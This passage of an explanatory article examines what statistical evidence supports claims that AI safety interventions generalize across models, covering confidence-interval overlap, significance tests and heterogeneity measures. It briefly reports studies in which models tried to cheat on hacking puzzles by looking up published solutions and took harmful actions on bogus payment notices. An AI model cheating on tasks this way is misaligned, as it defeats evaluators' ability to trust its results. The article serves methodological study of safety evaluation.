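# What evidence justifies claiming that a safety intervention generalizes across AI models

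## What it means for a safety intervention to generalize across models

A safety intervention is a change that developers or users make to an AI model, or to how they use it, to make its behaviour safer. It may be a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages), a training method, a filter that screens inputs or outputs, or a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it runs. Researchers usually test an intervention on a few language models. The intervention generalizes across models if its benefit also appears in models other than the one where researchers first found it. People use "generalizes" for several claims of very different strength, and evidence that amply supports one claim may give almost no support to another.

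Suppose researchers write a system prompt telling a model to decline dangerous requests. They try it on three models, count fewer harmful answers in all three, and report that the prompt works "across models". That phrase could mean those three models or every chatbot on the market.

### Measuring the effect in one model

An experiment of this kind has a control arm, where the model answers a set of harmful requests without the added prompt, and an intervention arm, where it answers the same requests with the prompt. The per-model effect is the difference in the rate of harmful answers between the two arms. If the rate falls from 30% to 18%, the effect is a reduction of 12 percentage points, or 40% relative to the control rate.

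The choice of scale matters a lot when researchers compare models, because models differ in how often they respond harmfully before any intervention. In *SafeTune* (2026), a study of a search-based method for reducing harmful output, Qwen3.5 0.8B initially responded harmfully to 74.5% of the test prompts and Deepseek-R1 1.5B to 5.8%. An intervention that halved both rates would lower Qwen's by 37 percentage points and Deepseek's by about 3, so its effects on the two models would look very different in percentage points but identical as relative changes.

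Every per-model effect is an estimate, since researchers try only some of the requests that users might send. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically move if they repeated the experiment with a fresh draw of requests. For two arms with *n* separate requests each, and harmful-answer rates *p* (control) and *q* (intervention), it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

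With rates of 30% and 18% and 224 requests per arm, the standard error of the difference is 4 percentage points. Using the same requests in both arms usually reduces it, because neither arm can then get harder requests by chance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this pairing, along with a correction for prompts that come in related groups.

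A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. A fall of 12 points with a standard error of 4 gives an interval from 4.2 to 19.8 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

Suppose the prompt lowers harmful answers by 12, 9, 15, 4 and 10 points in five invented models, A to E, with a standard error of 4 points for each estimate. These five models are the panel, the set on which researchers tested the intervention. Some may belong to the same model family, meaning that they share a developer, a base model or a training recipe. The target population is the set of models, tested or not, that the general claim is about, such as "chat models released in 2026" or "open-weight models under 10 billion parameters". It is often much harder to define than the panel.

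### Recipe and artefact

Saying that an intervention works in other models also leaves open what was transferred. Researchers can transfer the artefact itself, such as the same prompt text, the same vector, or the same filter with the same threshold. They can also transfer only the recipe, using the same method to make a new artefact for each model by retraining, refitting the vector or searching for better wording.

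Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested artefacts, meaning fixed interventions applied unchanged to each model. They gave 22 models from seven providers the same 23 hacking puzzles and watched for cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions. They added a mild or a severe instruction against cheating to the system prompts, using the same wording for every model and tuning neither instruction to any particular one. On average, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no instruction, 18.6% with the mild one and 8.5% with the severe one. *SafeTune* describes a search over a model's settings and prompt wording. Rerunning that search on each new model would test the recipe, while copying its result from one model to another would test an artefact.

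A steering vector found in one model may not work in another, even if the procedure for finding such vectors works in both. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the position of an attention head (a component that relates words to earlier words) within its layer is arbitrary, even between models with the same design and training data. By the same reasoning, a direction that corresponds to refusal in one model need not correspond to anything in another, and if the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the vector cannot be added at all. Software built around a model can have a milder version of this problem. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that tools relying on one vendor's features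 may need substantial re-engineering before they run on another vendor's model.

Whether an intervention reuses an artefact or refits a recipe affects how to interpret a failure. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, a paper on generalizing from social-science experiments, separate four things over which a finding may generalize: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Reusing an artefact changes the population (here, the models) but not the treatment, while refitting a recipe changes both. So when a refitted steering vector has no effect in a new model, the model may be resistant, or the researchers may have found a poor vector. Successes can also mislead, because an intervention tuned and scored on the same prompts will look better than it is.

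Evidence for a recipe is most useful to someone who can carry it out, so a company that can use a model only through its provider's interface gains little from learning that a retraining method works on every model.

### A ladder of claims

Authors often leave the scope of a conclusion unstated. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9) state their conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. The audit concerns what models can do, so the share may be different among papers on safety interventions, but this phrasing is familiar there too. Generic statements, which have no quantifier such as "all" or "most", make it easy to leave the scope unstated. *Generalization Bias in Large Language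 Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) notes that such statements obscure differences between members of a class. For example, "The prompt reduces harmful answers in language models" could mean that the prompt worked in all models, in most, or only in the three tested.

Medical statisticians faced the same ambiguity when combining trials of one treatment. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) distinguishes whether an effect exists in at least one study, whether it exists on average, whether it has the same direction in all studies, how much it varies, and what it would be in a new study. Replacing "study" with "model" in these questions gives most of the ladder below. "Works" here means that the true effect is a reduction in harm, though a stricter researcher could require a reduction of some useful size.

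| Claim | What would refute it | In the five-model example |
|---|---|---|
| It works in at least one model besides the first | No benefit in any other model | Supported if A came first: in C the interval is 7.2 to 22.8 |
| It works on average over the tested models | An average effect of zero, or an increase in harm | Supported: the average is 10, with an interval of 6.5 to 13.5 |
| It works in every tested model | One tested model with no benefit | Open: in D the interval is −3.8 to 11.8 |
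| Its size is about the same in each | Two tested models whose effects differ by more than matters in practice | Open: estimates run from 4 to 15 |
| It will work in most models of a stated kind | Failure in at least half of the models of that kind | Depends on whether A to E represent the kind |
| It will work in a particular untested model | No benefit when researchers test that model | No direct evidence |

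An observation refutes a claim only if it is precise enough. Model D's interval includes both zero change and a fall of 11 points, so the data do not establish whether the prompt works there.

An average effect across models does not show that an intervention works in most of them. If a prompt cut harmful answers by 50 points in one of five models and did nothing in the other four, the average cut would still be 10 points. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results showed no variation beyond noise, with 80 invented trials whose results differed widely, even in direction. The two sets had the same average effect and the same standard error. A confidence interval around an average measures how precisely researchers know the average, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* puts it, not how widely the individual effects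 spread.

Whether an intervention works in every tested model can depend on what researchers measure. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compared eight types of safety prompt on 13 models. It measured a model's general willingness to refuse separately from its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts had smaller effects on the ability to tell requests apart, improving it in some models and worsening it in others. A researcher who counted only refusals of harmful requests could therefore report a benefit in every model, even though much of what generalized was a tendency to refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

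Agreement in direction is also a much weaker finding than agreement in size. Egami and Hartman treat the two as separate goals and note that generalizing the size of an effect requires stronger assumptions. Under the severe anti-cheating prompt, attempted cheating fell in 19 of the 22 models and did not change in the other three, one of which had not cheated to begin with. But the rate fell from 56.5% of tasks to none for Claude Sonnet 5 and only from 52.2% to 43.5% for Grok 4.20, so an organisation that relied on Claude's result would have greatly overestimated the prompt's effect on Grok.

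A single failure can refute a claim about a named model but not a claim about most models of a kind. Kouremetis and colleagues could not predict a model's response from its family or from how much it cheated without instructions, and they concluded that evaluators must test each model. A model's name does not always identify the version tested, either. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) warn that providers do not always announce changes to commercial systems, so past results hold reliably only for the version tested.

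### Prompts and models as sampling units

More data on the same panel can settle the first four claims in the table. The last two are about models outside the panel, so adding prompts does little to settle them.

Suppose the researchers stop after models A, B and C but use 10,000 requests per arm in each. At harmful-answer rates like those above, the standard error of each per-model effect drops from 4 points to about 0.6. If the estimates stay at 12, 9 and 15, the average is 12, with a confidence interval of roughly 11.3 to 12.7. That interval is correct for the average over these three models, but it doesn't account for a model like D, where the true effect might be 4. The researchers have tens of thousands of observations but only three models, and testing a fourth would add evidence about how the effect varies across models that another million requests to the first three could not.

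A large number of responses can easily hide how few models were tested. Gupta and Tanwisuth analysed 2,420,427 responses from 13 models. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) describes a corresponding error in which researchers treat 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow. Experimental psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for the closely related error of analysing a sample, such as particular test items or answers, as if it were everything the researcher cared about. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies this idea to language models.

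Prompts still matter, because the effect measured on a single model can be too noisy to interpret. Kouremetis and colleagues tested an unusually large panel of models but ran each model only once on each of the 23 tasks under each prompt. Based on how often results flipped when no cheating was involved, they estimated that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks by chance. That is 17 percentage points, so they advise against interpreting smaller differences in a single model. More tasks or repeat runs would reduce this noise, but more models would not.

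Researchers can treat the models they test as fixed rather than as a sample from a larger population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random draws but models as fixed, on the grounds that researchers usually pick models on purpose and do not want to generalize to a population of them. That is a sound choice for a company with three models in service and no plans for a fourth. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends it as one option for small panels generally, since three models give only a very uncertain estimate of how much models vary. The conclusion then applies only to the models tested.

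## Why overlapping confidence intervals do not show that models respond alike

Models can respond differently to an intervention even when the confidence intervals for their effects overlap. Researchers who test an intervention on several models often plot each model's effect with its confidence interval, which makes it easy to conclude from overlap that the models respond alike. The five-model example is small enough to show with a little arithmetic why this conclusion doesn't follow.

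Suppose all five models answer harmfully 30% of the time without the safety prompt. With about 230 requests per arm, each standard error is close to 4 points, and each 95% interval extends 7.84 points on either side of its estimate.

| Model | Fall in harmful answers (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4.2 to 19.8 |
| B | 9 | 1.2 to 16.8 |
| C | 15 | 7.2 to 22.8 |
| D | 4 | −3.8 to 11.8 |
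| E | 10 | 2.2 to 17.8 |

All five intervals contain the values from 7.2 to 11.8. This overlap does not show that the prompt "had a consistent effect across models" of around 10 points, because the same intervals would also fit a prompt that lowers harmful answers by 20 points in C and has no effect in D.

### Testing the difference itself

Whether C and D respond differently is a question about the gap between their effects, here 11 points, and that gap has a standard error of its own. If the two estimates are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add:

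$$SE_{C-D} = \sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} = 4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.66$$

The gap is noisier than either estimate but less than twice as noisy, because random errors sometimes shift both estimates in the same direction and leave the gap about the same. Researchers usually call a gap significant when its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two true effects were equal, is below 5%. Here that happens once the gap passes 1.96 × 5.66 = 11.1 points, but the two intervals overlap until the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 7.84 + 7.84 = 15.7 points.

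For any two independent estimates with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the thresholds are

$$\text{no overlap: } 1.96\,(s_1 + s_2) \qquad\qquad \text{significant: } 1.96\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is always less than the sum of the standard errors themselves. Two estimates must therefore be further apart for their confidence intervals not to overlap than for their difference to be statistically significant. The ratio between these two thresholds is √2, or about 1.41, when the standard errors are equal, and smaller when they are unequal. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the same factor when it describes two separate intervals as jointly about 40% wider than the interval for their difference.

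So any gap between 11.1 and 15.7 points is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. For example, if D's estimate were 2 instead of 4, the gap between C and D would be 13 points, with a p-value of about 0.02, and their intervals would still overlap from 7.2 to 9.8.

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap rule with the standard test. Any difference that is significant under the overlap rule is also significant under the standard test, but not the reverse, so the overlap rule misses real differences more often. They advise against using the overlap rule for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better test.

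If the true effects in two models were 12 points apart, the standard test would detect the difference in about 56% of experiments like this one, but the overlap rule would detect it in only about 26%. If the true effects were equal, the overlap rule would wrongly indicate a difference in about 0.6% of experiments, far below the 5% that researchers normally accept. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on statistics for ecologists, reports a similar rate from simulations, in which 95% intervals for samples from populations with the same mean failed to overlap 0.5% of the time.

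The misreading is still common. Fisher's 2026 editorial for authors and reviewers, *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, lists it among the false interpretations of confidence intervals, drawing on *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide by Greenland, Senn and colleagues.

Overlap can also hide a benefit within a single model when researchers compare the control arm's interval with the intervention arm's. In model B, the fall in the harmful-answer rate from 30% to 21% is statistically significant, even though the two arms' intervals, roughly 24% to 36% and 16% to 26%, overlap. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, similarly takes heavily overlapping intervals with and without lightweight defences as a sign of "limited evidence of consistent improvement". The paper adds that its intervals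 are not formal tests. Its conclusion may well be right where the changes are small, but an interval for the change itself would be better evidence.

Using the same requests for every model makes the overlap rule worse still. Some requests are easier to defend against than others in all models, so the errors in two models' estimates tend to rise and fall together. If *r* is the correlation between those errors, then

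$$SE_{C-D} = \sqrt{s_C^2 + s_D^2 - 2\,r\,s_C\,s_D}$$

With *r* = 0.5, the standard error of the gap between C and D drops from 5.66 to 4, and the interval for the gap becomes 3.2 to 18.8 points. The prompt would then be significantly more effective in C than in D, although the plot of the five intervals would be the same. Researchers who keep the results for each request can account for this correlation by comparing the models request by request.

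### When researchers find no difference

If the estimates are independent, the difference between C and D is not significant even under the correct test. Their 11-point gap is just short of the 11.1 points needed for significance (p = 0.052). The other nine pairs are closer together, so no pair differs significantly, but this still does not show that the models respond alike.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed. The trial had only a 5% chance of finding a significant result even if the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile existed. The researchers found no significant difference and mistakenly took this to show that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included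 differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The five-model experiment could also miss real differences between models, though the problem is milder. If the prompt's true effects in two models differed by 8 points, nearly as much as the average effect of 10, the test would detect the difference in only about 29% of experiments. Raising that to 80% would take about 900 requests per arm.

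B and E have the closest estimates in the panel, 9 and 10, but the interval for the gap between them runs from −10.1 to 12.1 points. The prompt could be 12 points more effective in E than in B, or 10 points less. To show that two models respond alike, researchers have to say how large a gap would matter and then rule out anything larger with an equivalence test such as TOST (two one-sided tests). *CellChain* (2026), a benchmark that ran 18 models on questions about cell biology, warns against treating intervals that contain zero as evidence of equivalence.

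Judging similarity by overlap also makes models look more alike in smaller experiments, because fewer requests give wider intervals. In the table below, the estimates for C and D stay at 15 and 4, and only the number of requests changes.

| Requests per arm | Standard error | Interval for C | Interval for D | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 8 | −0.7 to 30.7 | −11.7 to 19.7 | 20.4 points |
| 230 | 4 | 7.2 to 22.8 | −3.8 to 11.8 | 4.7 points |
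| 920 | 2 | 11.1 to 18.9 | 0.1 to 7.9 | None |

The five models look most alike with 58 requests per arm, but all five intervals then include zero, so the experiment would not establish that the prompt works in any of them. With 920 requests per arm, the same estimates would show a clear difference between models C and D. If overlapping intervals counted as evidence of a consistent effect, researchers could make that finding more likely by collecting less data.

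Some AI security studies use very small samples per model. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in healthcare, tested five models with 20 attacks of each type. It calculates that, with 20 attacks, an observed success rate of 20% has a confidence interval of about 8% to 42%, and it treats its per-model results as indicative only. This caution is sensible because even observed rates of 10% and 40% have overlapping intervals at that sample size.

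Someone combining ten small studies of a diagnostic test found that all ten confidence intervals overlapped, and asked a statistics mailing list whether the studies might be too imprecise to show real differences. Röver (2020), in *Sample size and continuity correction*, replied that judging by overlap means comparing the distances between estimates with the widths of their intervals. This method therefore has the same limitations as I², a statistic for the share of variation not due to noise, which also depends on how precise the studies are.

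### When one effect is significant and another is not

The opposite mistake is to claim a difference that the data do not establish. In the five-model example, the effects in A, B, C and E are each significantly different from zero and the effect in D is not. This does not justify reporting that the prompt "works in four models but fails in D", or trying to explain what makes D resistant. The effects in A and D differ by only 8 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 19.1. Those in B and D differ by only 5, so D may respond just as well as B.

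Gelman and Stern (2006) made this error widely known in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. They emphasise that the problem isn't limited to results just either side of the 5% line, because even large changes in significance can correspond to small, nonsignificant changes in the effects. Gelman (2005) gives an example in a blog post. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant (p = 0.012), while the second is only one standard error from zero. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

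Two models with the same true effect can produce p-values much further apart than most people expect. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, Gelman (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which many would call very strong evidence. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the estimates would differ by (2.81 − 1.28)/√2, or about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. A difference of that size is unremarkable between two runs of the same experiment or between two models with the same true effect.

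The remedy is again to test the difference itself. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* explains that when researchers compare mutant mice with normal ones, they need a significant interaction between training and type of mouse to claim that training affects one group more. Here the interaction would be between the safety prompt and the model.

Counting the models with significant effects repeats the same error on a larger scale. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which found a significant reduction in deaths. Together the trials showed a highly significant reduction of 22%, but because most were not significant individually, doctors took a long time to recognize the main drug's value. An intervention with a significant effect in only five of 24 models might likewise work in nearly all of them.

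Two effects can also be equally significant but very different in size, as Gelman and Stern point out. In a recent misinformation experiment, for example, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Belief*, 2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as bogus payment requests, and simulated tools for acting on them. A short warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models.

| Model | Harmful actions without warning | With warning | Fall (points) |
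|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75% | 53% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 83% | 79% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 2 |

Only three models had falls of 20 points or more, so at least one of the four significant effects was a fall of 4 points or less. The count "four of five" groups that model with Gemini, where the warning prevented about three quarters of the harmful actions.

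### Plots as a first look

Plotted intervals are still useful. In *Introduction to Meta-Analysis 3*, a training session for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, Chaimani and Simmonds (2018) call inspecting the plot the usual first step and then move on to a formal test, Q. They treat a lack of overlap as a sign of heterogeneity. This is sound, because two independent intervals that do not overlap always imply a significant difference. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), a paper on measuring the abilities of language models, relies on this to decide when one model is better than another.

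In the misinformation experiment, a rough calculation that treats the two arms as independent puts the warning's effect at about 13 to 31 points in Llama and −4 to 12 points in Gemma-2-9B. These intervals do not overlap, so the warning very probably helped Llama more.

Readers can also adjust for the √2 factor by eye. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) suggests that two 95% intervals can overlap by about half of one arm (the distance from the estimate to the end of the interval) before the p-value reaches 0.05. C and D overlap by 4.7 points, slightly more than half of a 7.84-point arm, which fits their p-value of 0.052. Authors can instead plot 84% intervals, which best mimicked a 5% test in *Contrasting Diversity Values*. Both rules assume independent estimates, so they remain too strict when every model answers the same requests and their errors are positively correlated.

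There is a case for a stricter rule when comparing several models. Five models make ten pairs, and if all five true effects were equal, the measured effects of at least one pair would still differ by more than 11.1 points in about 29% of experiments. Tukey's test, a standard correction for comparing every pair in a group, raises the threshold for five models to 15.4 points, almost the same as the 15.7 at which the intervals separate. This match is a coincidence, because the correct threshold rises from 11.1 points with two models to about 20 with twenty, while the overlap rule stays at 15.7.

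Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which gaps in a ranking are statistically significant. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After correcting for the 36 possible pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

All these calculations assume that the estimates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the usual formulas with fewer than a few hundred test items and recommends Bayesian intervals for the difference between two models.

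### Shared measurement and untested models

Models can also show similar results because researchers measured them all with the same flawed instrument. Experiments on safety interventions often use a judge, typically another AI model, to label answers as harmful or harmless. Suppose the judge treats any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. The safety prompt leads every model to open a third of its harmful answers with an apology but still give the harmful content. The measured rate of harmful answers then falls from 30% to 20% in all five models, although none has become safer. Testing more requests would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct this error.

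Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for mistakes by the judge that scores the models' answers. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of models that use tools, states that its intervals leave out these mistakes and the uncertainty from fitting the interventions and choosing their strength. Researchers can look for the judge's mistakes by having people label a sample of answers from each model and each arm, or by scoring the answers again with a different judge.

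The test procedure can also influence the results. In their main experiment, Kanaan and colleagues asked each model to rate a notice's credibility before giving it the chance to act. When they left out the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average, and by 8 to 25 points in every model except Qwen, which was already at 99%. The rating step was therefore itself a safety intervention. The researchers also trained two of the models on false notices, and this training protected them less without the rating step. If the researchers had always included that step, they could have credited the training with protection that partly depended on the test.

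Even precise agreement between models is evidence only about the models tested. Kanaan and colleagues found that the warning produced falls of 22, 20 and 22 points in Llama, Gemma-2-27B and Gemini, with overlapping intervals. The fall was only 2 points in Qwen and 4 in Gemma-2-9B, which belongs to the same family as Gemma-2-27B. If they had tested only the first three models, they could reasonably have expected a fall of about 20 points in the next one.

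Some recent papers limit their claims accordingly. *CellChain* notes that its intervals do not measure uncertainty over model families or future models, even though its panel includes 18 models. *When Derived Measurements Mislead* (2026), a study of language models that trust medical measurements too readily, found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5. It treats the three as a fixed panel and limits its claim to them.

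## Measuring how much the effect differs between models

Comparing models two at a time is unwieldy, since a panel of 22 makes 231 pairs. Statisticians who combine medical trials have the same problem, and they use three statistics, Q, I² and τ (tau), to summarize all the trials at once. All three concern heterogeneity, which here means real differences in the intervention's effect between models, beyond measurement noise. Q tests whether there is any heterogeneity, I² is the share of the variation between estimates that is due to it, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, in percentage points. τ is the most relevant to whether an intervention will work in other models, but a small panel can only estimate it very roughly.

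### Working out Q, I² and τ

Let $y_i$ be the estimated effect in model *i* and $s_i$ its standard error. Each estimate gets the weight $w_i = 1/s_i^2$, so precise estimates count for more in the average. Q adds up the squared distances from that average, each with the same weight:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i} \qquad\qquad Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2$$

If all *k* models have the same true effect, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is *k* − 1. With five models, noise alone should therefore give a Q of about 4.

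In the five-model example, harmful answers fall by 10 points on average, and the five estimates differ from that average by 2, −1, 5, −6 and 0 points. The squares of these differences add up to 66. Every standard error is 4, so Q is 66/16, or 4.1, which is almost exactly what noise alone would produce (p = 0.39).

I² and τ² both start from the amount by which Q exceeds *k* − 1:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q} \qquad\qquad \tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}$$

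Researchers set both to zero when Q is below *k* − 1. Here I² is 0.125/4.125, or 3%. When the standard errors are equal, the formula for τ² reduces to the variance of the estimates (16.5) minus the variance due to noise (16), which leaves 0.5. So τ is about 0.7 points. Chaimani and Simmonds note that some other estimators of τ² perform better than this one under certain conditions. Restricted maximum likelihood, a common alternative, gives the same answer here.

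A paper could report this result as "no evidence of heterogeneity (I² = 3%, p = 0.39)". If τ really were 0.7 and the true effects followed a bell curve around 10 points, the prompt would lower harmful answers by 8.6 to 11.4 points in about 95% of models.

### How large τ could be

The estimate of 0.7 needs a confidence interval, and the Q-profile method provides one. It tries out different values of τ. If the true effects have standard deviation τ, each estimate varies around the average with variance $s_i^2 + \tau^2$, so researchers can recalculate Q using that larger variance:

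$$Q(\tau) = \sum \frac{(y_i - \bar{y})^2}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The average also changes with τ if the standard errors are unequal. At the true τ, this adjusted Q, written Q(τ), should follow the chi-squared distribution. With 4 degrees of freedom, 95% of draws from that distribution lie between 0.48 and 11.14, so the confidence interval contains every τ for which Q(τ) falls in this range.

In the example, Q(τ) is 66/(16 + τ²). It is 4.1 at τ = 0, well inside the range, and falls to the lower limit of 0.48 when τ is about 11. So the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 11 points.

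This interval is very wide in practical terms. With a mean of 10 and a τ of 11, about 18% of models would have a true effect below zero, meaning that the safety prompt made them more harmful. The same data are also compatible with a prompt that works equally well on every model, and an I² of 3% provides very little evidence about which is true.

Using more requests would raise the lower limit of the interval for τ, but the upper limit would stay high because there are still only five models. Suppose the researchers used four times as many requests and got the same five estimates, now with standard errors of 2. Q would rise to 16.5 (p = 0.002) and the interval for τ would be 1.4 to 11.5 points. Even if they measured the five effects perfectly, the interval would still be 2.4 to 11.7 points.

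### What a non-significant Q is worth

Q often misses heterogeneity in small panels. The table shows how it performs with five models and standard errors of 4, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

| True τ (points) | Chance that Q is significant | Chance that I² and estimated τ are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59% |
| 3 | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 18% |
| 9 | 82% | 4% |

A τ of 5 would matter to most users. With a mean effect of 10 points, the effect in most models would range from about 0 to 20 points, yet the test would miss this variation more than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time with five models would take about 700 requests per arm, three times as many as in the example.

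Differences between models are even harder to detect when a paper tests an intervention on only two. If the standard errors are 4 and τ is 8, Q is non-significant in about 62% of experiments and the estimate of τ is zero in about 34%. Röver and Friede (2023), in *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"*, studied the same problem in medicine, using 26 pairs of trials that researchers had planned jointly with the same treatments and the same criteria for admitting patients. The confidence intervals overlapped in all 26 pairs, and the estimate of τ was zero in 65% of them. But Q was significant in four pairs, and chance alone would produce only one or two, so the effect probably did differ within some pairs. They conclude that a single pair gives very little evidence about whether the effects differ.

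The opposite problem arises in very large experiments. With 10,000 requests per arm in each of five models, Q would detect a τ of only 2 points about 94% of the time. Chaimani and Simmonds warn that in reviews of many trials, Q can similarly detect differences too small to matter to patients. They also point out that testing whether heterogeneity exists is not very helpful if some is inevitable, as it surely is among language models from different developers.

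### Why I² is a proportion and not an amount

For equally precise estimates, the quantity that I² estimates is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

It therefore depends on both the noise and how much the true effects differ. In the table below, the true effects always have a standard deviation of 3 points, and only the number of requests changes.

| Requests per arm | Standard error | True τ | Share of variation due to heterogeneity |
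|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 8 | 3 | 12% |
| 230 | 4 | 3 | 36% |
| 920 | 2 | 3 | 69% |
| 3,700 | 1 | 3 | 90% |

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed this by simulation. They took a real meta-analysis and simulated larger and larger versions of its trials, with less and less noise in the results. As the trials grew, I² rose to nearly 100%, while the estimates of τ² stayed the same on average. They recommend judging heterogeneity by whether it is large enough to matter clinically.

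An I² of 50% can mean a τ of 1 point if the standard errors are 1 point, or a τ of 8 points if they are 8. I² is therefore especially awkward for comparing AI experiments. A test that automatically scores thousands of short answers tends to produce a high I² even when the models respond almost alike, while an expensive test of agents on 20 tasks tends to produce a low one.

Small panels also bias I². *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* reports that with seven studies and no true heterogeneity, I² is 12 percentage points too high on average, because researchers round negative values up to zero. When true heterogeneity accounts for 80% of the variation, I² can be 28 points too low on average. The same calculation for five models with identical effects gives an average I² of about 14%.

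The uncertainty is a bigger problem than the bias. Converting the interval for τ in the five-model example gives an interval for I² of 0% to 88%, which covers most of the possible range. According to *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals*, I² may be particularly unreliable with fewer than about ten trials. Few panels of language models are larger than that.

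Many researchers describe an I² of 25% as low, 50% as moderate and 75% as high. The statisticians who suggested these labels did so tentatively, and only for randomized medical trials. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a 2026 review, finds no theoretical justification for fixed thresholds. It is much better to report τ, which is in the same units as the effect, along with its interval. However, *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of meta-analyses reported τ or τ².

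### Testing for differences on the raw answers

The formula for Q assumes that the estimates are independent, but researchers usually send every model the same requests. If the errors in the five estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the differences between models has half the variance that the formula assumes. For the same five effects, Q then doubles to 8.3 (p = 0.08), I² rises from 3% to 52%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0.7 to 2.9 points.

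Researchers who have kept the individual answers can deal with this by fitting a regression. A common choice is a logistic regression, in which *p* is the probability that model *j* answers harmfully and *x* is 1 with the safety prompt and 0 without it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j + b\,x + c_j\,x$$

Here $a_j$ reflects how often model *j* answers harmfully without the prompt, *b* is the prompt's effect in a reference model, say A, and $c_j$ is the prompt's effect in model *j* minus its effect in A. The $c_j$ terms are the interaction between model and intervention, and a Wald test with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom checks whether they are all zero. This is the same test as Q in a different form, and the Wald statistic equals Q exactly if the regression uses percentage points and the estimates are independent. The regression has the advantage of allowing for correlation between answers to the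 same request and for differences in topic or difficulty.

A mixed model treats the per-model effects as draws from a normal distribution and so estimates τ directly. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* applies this approach to medical trials with many centres. It found considerable bias when there were few studies and little heterogeneity, so having the raw data does not make up for having few models.

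### An intervention that helps some models and hurts others

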